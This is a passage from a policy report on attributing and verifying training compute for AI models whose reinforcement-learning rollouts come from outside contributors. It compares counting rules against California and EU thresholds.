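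It also doesn't take many contributors. If a coordinator leaves a share u of its equal contributors out of its records, and the regulator checks n contributors at random, the chance of finding none of the missing ones is

(1 − u)^n

If the coordinator of the example run left out 11% of its contributors, the run would appear to be exactly at California's threshold, and checking 26 of the 10,000 contributors would reveal the omission with about 95% probability. If the coordinator instead understated everyone's work by 11%, checking a single contributor might be enough, but only if that contributor's own records were off by less than 11%.

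Drawing the sample is difficult because a list of contributors supplied by the coordinator will omit anyone missing from the coordinator's records. Cloud companies can identify their customers, and payment services can identify whom a coordinator has paid. Volunteers receive no payments, so there may be no independent list of them unless they come forward.

Receipts also cover only the work that the coordinator paid for. A paid node may have no receipt for a rollout that arrived too late, while a rented machine costs the same whether or not the trainer uses its output. Electricity readings include all the work, but it is hard to isolate one run's share if the meter also serves other computers or a household. A contributor may also overstate its work to get paid more, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the coordinator lied.

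### Machine-hours and electricity

The most direct way to get a maximum is to add up all the machines that could have taken part:

C_max = number of chips × seconds available × highest possible speed

The regulator doesn't have to know what the machines were doing. The result is a true maximum if the count of chips is complete, but it can be far too high. If each contributor in the example run has eight H100s running at 10% of peak, the rollouts take about 152 million chip-hours in total. At full speed, the same chips could have done 5.4×10^26 FLOP in that time, ten times the actual figure.

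The base model and updates leave 4.8×10^25 FLOP under California's threshold. At that assumed speed, the pool would use this up in one week, and the run lasts about eleven weeks. A coordinator that had stayed below the threshold could therefore rarely prove it from chip-hours alone.

A checker could narrow the gap by measuring the best speed the machines can reach on this particular work. This would involve renting the same type of server, generating rollouts with the same model and recording the tokens per second. If the best result were 1.5 times the contributors' average speed, the maximum for the example run would be 1.33×10^26 FLOP instead of 5.9×10^26. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using estimates of the highest realistic utilisation, but they expect significant errors to remain because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%. They also warn that if a regulator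 assumes high efficiency, honest but inefficient operators may be unable to explain where their chip-hours went. Operators that generate rollouts are likely to have this problem more than most.

An outsider could also estimate operations from electricity use. Baker and colleagues would multiply a chip's power draw by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy and add up the results over time. At 700 watts per chip, the example run's rollouts would use up to 106 gigawatt-hours, or about 10,600 kilowatt-hours per contributor. But energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and how much data the chip moves, so the same power reading can correspond to very different totals. Generating rollouts probably makes the estimate harder, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory.

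A physical count can also differ from the legal one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5×10^25, because they recalculated intermediate results to save memory. Under the European guidelines, that developer would be right to leave out the extra operations. Baker and colleagues note that such recalculation normally happens in training, not when a model only generates text, so it should affect the count less for rollouts than for updates.

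An inspector may at least be able to use sensors to identify what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 processor during permitted work, then tested whether a detector trained only on those recordings would flag other work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training mixed with permitted work. The test used one processor and a model with 168 million weights, and the method depends on complete and genuine recordings of the permitted work.

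The result is less encouraging for rollouts, though, because the work Kimpson treated as permitted was reading prompts, generating text and idling. A contributor's machine does the same things, so a sensor that distinguishes training from text generation would probably classify rollouts as permitted. An inspector would still need to know which model was running and where the text went.

### How many machines could there be?

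A capacity limit only works if someone knows how many chips there are. Cloud companies know this for their own data centres. For home machines, Kryś and colleagues write that there is still no precise estimate of how much computing power could be pooled. They cite Folding@home, a volunteer scientific computing project that had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, the example run's rollouts would take about 1.7 years. This is only an indication of scale, not a maximum, because Folding@home did a different kind of calculation and newer cards are much faster at the arithmetic that language models use.

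A rough upper limit could still show that a small volunteer project is below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people each contribute one gaming card with a peak of 100 trillion FLOP per second for eleven weeks. Together, the cards could do at most about 7×10^24 FLOP. Adding the compute for the example run's base model and updates would bring the total to at most 5.9×10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold. The regulator would still need evidence that there were 10,000 cards and not 100,000, which a list of anonymous addresses doesn't provide.

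### Chips that sign their own usage

In principle, a chip could count its own operations and sign the result with a key that the chip's owner can't copy. An outsider could then add up the signed totals from all the chips, if they trusted the manufacturer, the security of the keys and the completeness of the list of chips. The count could be almost exact, unlike an estimate based on running time or electricity use.

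*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use such records to prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. The developer would provide verified records of everything its data centres had run, then show that none of the work belonged to such a run and that it added up to the data centres' total capacity. If a tenth of the capacity were unexplained, the developer could have hidden at most that tenth. This method checks completeness better than any other proposal, but it requires every data centre involved to account for all its customers' work, including work unrelated to the run.

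Hardware that would let an outsider check the total without trusted logs is still years away. Ansari rates 20 hardware measures and finds that those most useful for checking treaties are also the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari classes tamper-resistant metering and cryptographic proof of training as still needing research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the feature. Even if chipmakers had started this year, enough chips would not have it until the early 2030s.

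Some hardware features could be useful for rollouts sooner than for training. The H100 can run work in a protected area and sign a statement about the software there, but Ansari reports that this doesn't yet extend to work shared between several processors. Training a large model takes thousands of processors, while a rollout machine needs only enough to hold the model. INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes fit on a single H100. The example run's policy has at least 200 gigabytes of weights in 16-bit format, so it would need several processors or heavy compression.

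Other assessments are also mixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of matching declared work to total capacity as medium. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build several independent verification methods, but that anyone determined could probably get around the technical ones until research advances substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews closer to ready, although nobody knows how well these would work. Ansari rates several measures as usable now, including cloud billing records, rough monitoring of electricity and physical inspections. Billing records are incomplete because each provider sees only its own customers, and they leave out privately owned machines.

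What an outsider can use depends mainly on who owns the contributing machines:

| Method | What the outsider must trust | Rented data centres | Paid nodes | Anonymous home machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the training | The saved data and weights, partly checkable | Updates only | Updates only | Updates only |
| Published rollouts and a retested discard rate | That there were no other discards | Useful estimate | Useful estimate | Useful estimate |
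| Contributors' own records | The list of contributors | Good, from bills | Fair, from payments | Poor |
| Machine-hours at top speed | The count of machines | A real maximum, often too high | A maximum only if nodes are identified | None |
| Signed usage | The chipmaker and the list of chips | Promising, but years away | Possible with suitable chips | Unlikely |

A regulator could get a real maximum today only for rented data centres, and it would have to ask every company that might have supplied machines. For paid nodes, the most practical approach is probably to retest the discard rate and compare the total with payment records. For anonymous home machines, an outsider will hardly ever get a maximum.

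### How far from the threshold is far enough?

The example run's total is only 6% above California's threshold, so an estimate with the 30% error that the European guidelines allow can't show whether the run crossed it. Even if the regulator knew the compute for the base model and the updates exactly, it would need to know the rollout compute to within 11%. Including or omitting attention can change an estimate by almost that much.

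If the other figures are reliable, valid proofs for 240 trillion of the 270 trillion generated tokens would show that the run reached the threshold. A coordinator whose run stayed just below the threshold has no equivalent way to prove it.

The table shows how far the best estimate would have to be from the threshold. The base model and updates are the same as in the example run, and only the amount of rollout compute varies.

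| What the regulator knows | Clearly below 10^26 if the estimated total is under | Clearly above 10^26 if the estimated total is over |
|---|---|---|
| The whole total to within 30% | 7.7×10^25 | 1.43×10^26 |
| The rollouts to within 30%, the rest exactly | 8.9×10^25 | 1.21×10^26 |
| A maximum for the rollouts of 1.5 times the true figure, the rest exactly | 8.4×10^25 | Cannot show this |
| A maximum for the rollouts of ten times the true figure, the rest exactly | 5.7×10^25 | Cannot show this |
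| The base model to within a factor of three, the rest exactly | Never | 1.27×10^26 |

With the 30% margin, any total between 7.7×10^25 and 1.43×10^26 remains in doubt. The last row may be the most troubling for regulators. If they have only an outside estimate for the base model, they can't clear the coordinator's model, however carefully they check the contributors.

### California has to consider verifiability

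When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, California's Act requires it to consider whether outsiders can check who is covered. The aim, under section 22757.14(b)(5) in AGORA's copy, is definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

When outsiders generate the rollouts, the total under the present definition is hard to verify without trusted logs, because it depends on discarded work that leaves no trace in the model. But the clause only sets out what the department must consider. It doesn't require developers to keep or hand over records, and the department may give more weight to another consideration, such as consistency with federal rules.

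The recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the department doesn't appear to have published a draft since. Outside experts are also still discussing whom the law should cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

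A state report separate from the Department of Technology's recommendations on definitions goes further on verification. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from 18 November, the Government Operations Agency wants to require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. California also recently passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. The release doesn't mention outside rollouts.

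Checking during training would help especially with rollouts, because an auditor who arrives after the release may find that the coordinator has deleted the discarded rollouts and that many contributors have left. If contributors sent the auditor a token count and a proof for each rollout as they uploaded it, the auditor's record wouldn't depend on what the coordinator kept. The record would still miss unfinished attempts and contributors who didn't report, but it would include most of the work the trainer later discarded.

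## Which attribution rule would work best?

Outsiders can seldom confirm a run's full total, so it matters which total the law requires and from whom. Existing laws mix several approaches. Legislators could choose more deliberately among at least five rules:

- Under a model rule, all compute counts toward the model, and whoever controls and releases the model has the duties.
- Under an own-machines rule, each party answers only for the compute it ran itself.
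- Under a direction rule, a party answers for the compute it paid for or directed.
- Under a group rule, everyone who took part answers jointly for the total.
- Under an updates-only rule, rollouts don't count, and the total consists of the update compute and the base model's compute.

Ideally, the rule would let a party calculate its compute total before training starts and let others check it. The result would be the same however the participants divided the work, no operation would be counted twice, and people with no control over the model would have no duties. California's law, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the Department of Technology to consider similar aims, and also whether the definitions are simple to apply.

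The rules give these results for the example run, leaving aside the base model's developer, which has 4×10^25 FLOP for its own model in every case:

| Rule | Coordinator's total | Each contributor's total | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.06×10^26 | None | Coordinator | Coordinator |
| Own machines | 1.2×10^25 | 5.4×10^21 | Coordinator | Nobody |
| Direction | 6.6×10^25 | None | Coordinator | Nobody |
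| Group, without the base model | 6.6×10^25, shared | 6.6×10^25, shared | Everyone jointly | Nobody |
| Group, with the base model | 1.06×10^26, shared | 1.06×10^26, shared | Everyone jointly | Everyone jointly |
| Updates only | 5.2×10^25 | None | Coordinator | Nobody |

The coordinator is over the European threshold under every rule, so in Europe the choice of rule matters mainly for smaller runs. In California, the choice determines whether the coordinator is over the threshold, because the total passes 10^26 only if it includes both the rollouts and the base model.

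### Counting everything toward the model

The best reason for the model rule is that a compute threshold is supposed to indicate what a model might be able to do, which doesn't depend on who owned the machines. The rule gives the same total whether the compute comes from ten contributors, 10,000, or two companies that train the same weights one after the other. It also puts the duties on the party that can stop the run. European law, as the European Commission interprets it, comes closest to this rule.

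The main objection is that a company could inherit an enormous compute total by making a tiny change to someone else's model. A minimum size for modifications, such as the Commission's one third, mostly solves this. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also see the appeal of a separate threshold for further development of a model that already exceeds the main threshold, but they don't recommend a figure.

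Someone other than the party controlling training could also release the model. A contributor that did little of the training but has the latest weights could publish them before the coordinator has tested them. Some duties, such as keeping records and testing intermediate versions, would therefore have to begin during training.

### Own machines, and the comparison with carbon

Nobody appears to have proposed the own-machines rule for runs with outside rollouts, so the case for it here is analysis rather than anyone's stated position. The rule is attractive as bookkeeping because each party knows its own machines, no operation is counted twice, and the figures add up to the physical total. But each party's total depends entirely on how the participants divide the work, and the coordinator could divide even the updates. If six companies took turns running the trainer in the example run, each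 would do 2×10^24 FLOP, and none of them would reach even the European threshold.

Greenhouse-gas accounting has a similar problem. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for company reports, scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own furnaces and vehicles, scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain, including the use of its products. A steelmaker's furnace emissions are scope 1 for the steelmaker and scope 3 for a carmaker that buys the steel, so both may report the same tonne. The standard allows this because scope 1 shows where emissions occur, while scope 3 shows which other companies could reduce them, for example by changing suppliers.

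In these terms, the rollouts in the example run are scope 1 for the contributors, and the base model's training is scope 1 for its developer. Both are scope 3 for the coordinator. Two parties can therefore correctly report the same operations, as long as nobody adds the scopes together.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so 10,000 small emitters matter as much as one large emitter with the same total. The comparison fails because compute thresholds are about how much compute goes into a single model, and 10,000 separate models of 5.4×10^21 FLOP each are very different from one model of 5.4×10^25 FLOP. It therefore makes sense to tax each tonne of carbon once, when somebody burns or sells the fuel, but a compute rule built the same way would miss the large model.

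Double counting also matters more for compute than for emissions. Scope 3 emissions figures mostly lead to disclosure, so an overlap does little harm, but counting compute twice could push a model past a threshold that creates new duties. Compute can also be harder to estimate afterward, because discarded rollouts may leave no record, while a company can estimate many of its emissions from fuel receipts.

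### Counting what a party paid for or directed

Casper and colleagues come closest to proposing the direction rule. They would count compute from a developer's own activities, purchases and partnerships, and would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. This fits how people normally think about outsourcing, where a company that orders work remains responsible for it. The company can also limit the work in advance.

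For rented machines, others can check at least part of the total. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which a cloud company estimates how much compute each customer has used. The company doesn't need to know what the customer was doing, because the customer's total is an upper limit for any single job. But if a coordinator uses twenty cloud companies, each one sees only its own part, and compute from volunteers leaves no billing records.

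The party that pays isn't always the one that directs the work. In a volunteer project, the contributors pay for their own electricity while the coordinator directs the work. Elsewhere, a foundation might pay while a start-up directs. If the law charges anyone who does either, the foundation and the start-up are each charged with the full total. If it charges only a party that does both, nobody is charged with the volunteers' rollouts. Direction seems the better test, because it charges whoever controls the run. Casper and colleagues leave crowdsourced projects to more detailed standards.

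A bigger weakness is the treatment of the base model. Casper and colleagues exclude existing open resources that the developer gets for free. They argue that records of how such resources were made are often inconsistent, and that everyone already has access to the capability they provide. In the example run, the coordinator's total for the same finished model is 6.6×10^25 if the base model is a free download and 1.06×10^26 if the coordinator bought the weights.

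Companies could also take turns training a model. Suppose three companies each add 6.6×10^25 FLOP to the open weights that the previous company released. The final model has used about 2×10^26 FLOP in total, but no company is over California's threshold. The partnership definition applies only if the companies have a formal agreement. As a further safeguard, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within six months, so that a coordinator couldn't publish its own base model just to remove it from the total.

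### Joint responsibility

Some projects want contributors to own the model together. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that people who supply computation receive ownership in proportion to what they supply. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company developing decentralised training. Extending the proposal from ownership to legal duties is this report's analysis, but it is a natural step, since people who share the profits might be expected to share the obligations. The best feature of such a rule is that someone is always responsible, even if no coordinator exists or the authorities can't find one.

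Sharing by compute, however, assigns most of the responsibility to the wrong participants. Suppose the participants in the example run divided a $1 million penalty according to the work each did after the base model. Each contributor would owe about $82, while the coordinator, which made nearly all the decisions, would owe only about $182,000. Making each participant liable for the whole amount, as in a general partnership, would be even harsher.

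Long's design would give contributors even less control than they had in INTELLECT-2. Each machine would hold only part of the model, and extracting all the weights would cost at least as much as training from scratch. No participant could shut the model down alone either, which Long calls the no-off problem. Long argues that openness and shared governance would still make such systems less risky than today's centralised ones. Even if that's true, a duty to withdraw a dangerous model would be of little use if the people who bore it couldn't carry it out. The ownership credentials would also be transferable, so legislators would have to decide whether responsibility for past contributions passes to the buyer.

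### Leaving the rollouts out

The updates-only rule is more defensible than it might seem because it gives the same total to two coordinators with practically identical models, even if one discarded far more rollouts. The coordinator also knows its own updates well, and inspectors can check them by rerunning a sample.

Nobody seems to propose exactly this rule for reinforcement learning, although the industry paper that asked the Commission not to count synthetic data came close. Casper and colleagues oppose narrow counts in general, because work outside the final training can still be essential to the model and because developers can exploit whatever the count omits. In reinforcement learning, a coordinator could put its effort into finding better rollouts instead of doing more updates. At the example run's proportions, the updates would have to be five times as large for the updates-only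 total to reach 10^26, and the full total would then be 3.7×10^26.

A compromise would be to count only the rollouts that the trainer used. This gives 5.6×10^25 for the example run, but it leaves out the search that found the useful rollouts.

| Rule | Known in advance? | Can others check it? | Does splitting change it? | Does it double count? | Duties without control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
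| Model | Roughly, if the base model's figure is available | Often only a minimum | Hardly | Yes, across models that share compute | Few, given a minimum for modifications |
| Own machines | Yes | Updates well, rollouts poorly | Completely | No | No |
| Direction | Roughly, and the coordinator can set a limit | Fairly well for rented machines | Yes, if companies work in relay | If payer and director differ | No, if direction is the test |
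| Group | Not by contributors | Poorly, and the member list is a further problem | Little, if the whole group is known | Yes, if each member has the full total | Yes |
| Updates only | Yes, apart from the base model | Better than the others | Little, but moving work into rollouts lowers it | Only the base model | No |

The model rule seems best, with a minimum for modifications and with direction as the test of who controls the model before release. Its main drawback is that outsiders often can't confirm the total. Contributors could help by keeping records, a much lighter duty than being responsible for the model.

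Legislators who care most about how easily a rule can be checked could instead combine the updates-only rule with a lower threshold. A threshold of 5×10^25 operations would barely cover the example run, and it would also cover many conventionally trained models that used as little as half the compute of California's current threshold.

### Does a swarm get less from its compute?

All five rules treat an operation on a stranger's machine like one in a data centre. The organiser of a swarm, a large pool of scattered machines, could object that its compute produces less capability. INTELLECT-2, which was trained with contributors' compute, looks like a good example. Prime Intellect reported a small gain in mathematics over the base model, but Kryś and colleagues cite an independent retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the base model.

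It isn't clear that the scattered machines were the cause. Kryś and colleagues also name more general problems with reinforcement learning as a possible cause, and there is some support for that. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compares reasoning models under the same conditions, repeating the smaller mathematics tests ten times. Most of the models that developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small DeepSeek model did not improve significantly on it. As far as is known, these training runs had no outside contributors.

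The clearest exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 for its base model. Prime Intellect's team had repeated this run with delayed rollouts and found no loss, so delay alone probably doesn't explain INTELLECT-2's result. The starting model may matter more. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning gave significant gains when it started from Qwen 2.5 base models, whereas INTELLECT-2 started from a model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning.

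Small differences between scores are also unreliable. *A Sober Look* found that running the same model on different computing clusters could change its AIME 2024 result by up to 8%. INTELLECT-2's reported gain of 2.2 points on a 30-problem competition amounts to less than one problem.

INTELLECT-3 did much better. Senghaas and colleagues report that it beat Z.ai's finished version of the same base model on every benchmark they tried, and a model three times its size on several. A model can therefore improve a lot even when rollouts are separated from updates and lag behind them. But the company trained INTELLECT-3 on one managed cluster, so the result isn't evidence that volunteers' machines would have done as well.

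The evidence of a loss is better when scattered machines compute the updates themselves. Epoch AI describes DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of a model and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. By a simple extrapolation, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single cluster to match its performance. The example run avoids this loss because it computes its updates in one place.

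A general discount for swarms would be hard to justify on this evidence. A swarm's efficiency depends on its base model, tasks and software. Emissions accounting can use conversion factors, such as the one for expressing methane as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, because they mainly reflect physics.

European law is more flexible. A provider whose model is over 10^25 FLOP can use benchmark results to argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough. A swarm over the threshold could therefore escape the extra duties if it wasted its compute, and a swarm below it could have them if it used its compute unusually well.

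### Testing capabilities instead

If compute is only a stand-in for capability, legislators could test capability directly instead of counting rollouts. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that is based on risk-relevant capabilities and can be updated as the technology changes. This has clear advantages for outside rollouts, because equally capable models are treated equally however many rollouts their coordinators discarded, and anyone can repeat the tests if the weights are public.

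But the results may come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to establish, and that experts still disagree about how to measure them. They add that developers would have a reason not to look for a dangerous capability if finding it brought new duties.

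These weaknesses are worse for a small coordinator with a large swarm. It may lack the resources for serious testing, and by the time it discovers a dangerous ability, 10,000 contributors may already have the weights. Thoroughly testing each version before sending it out would leave contributors idle if versions came as often as in INTELLECT-2, which sent out more than one an hour. Testing only occasional versions would be more practical but could miss a sudden change.

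A capability test also only determines which models the law covers. Legislators would still need a rule about who controls the model, because somebody has to run the test and act on the result.

### Regulating large companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. As an example, they suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. One reason they give is that training compute is becoming too hard to define. They ask whether it should include synthetic data, repeated work after a failed run, or learning that continues after release. Different states could answer differently, companies could exploit the details, and regulators would have to investigate training methods to stop them. Spending is easier for a non-specialist to follow, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more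 slowly than their models do.

Basing duties on overall spending avoids the attribution problem almost completely for a large developer that rents machines to generate rollouts, because nobody needs to know how many rollouts it discarded.

It works much less well for a swarm. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour. If the trainer runs at 40% of peak speed, the updates in the example run take about 8.4 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million. The rollouts take 152 million chip-hours and cost about $300 million. A coordinator that pays for everything spends roughly $320 million, and one that gets its rollouts from volunteers spends about $17 million. Neither would reach $1 billion unless it had large other costs, although the model is over California's compute threshold.

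*Regulating the AI Frontier*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the cost of training the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But a coordinator doesn't pay for compute that volunteers donate, so a spending threshold would almost certainly miss a coordinator with little money that a compute threshold could include.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to divide their spending among several legal entities, but they say courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. That approach works well for shell companies but doesn't help with a swarm, whose contributors really are independent. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for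 how to regulate those developers. California's legislature also found, according to AGORA's copy of the Act, that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and might then require further legislation.

How urgent this is depends on how large swarms become. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised pre-training runs at about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, but found they had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. One as well funded as Bitcoin's infrastructure might reach 3×10^27. Even so, Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

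Long is more optimistic about what payment could achieve, noting that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while 350,000 H100s would use about 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train language models, so the comparison shows only how much hardware a reward can attract. Swarms don't have to reach the frontier to cross the legal thresholds, though, because those thresholds are fixed numbers.

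Combining triggers could cover both kinds of coordinator. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough on its own. The spending threshold would then cover large companies without any dispute over rollouts, and the compute threshold with the model rule would cover coordinators that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed triggers a possible intermediate step, but warn that they keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute. With either threshold sufficient, disputes over counting would at least be confined to small coordinators near the compute threshold. By contrast, California and New York currently impose their heaviest duties only on developers above both the compute and the revenue thresholds.
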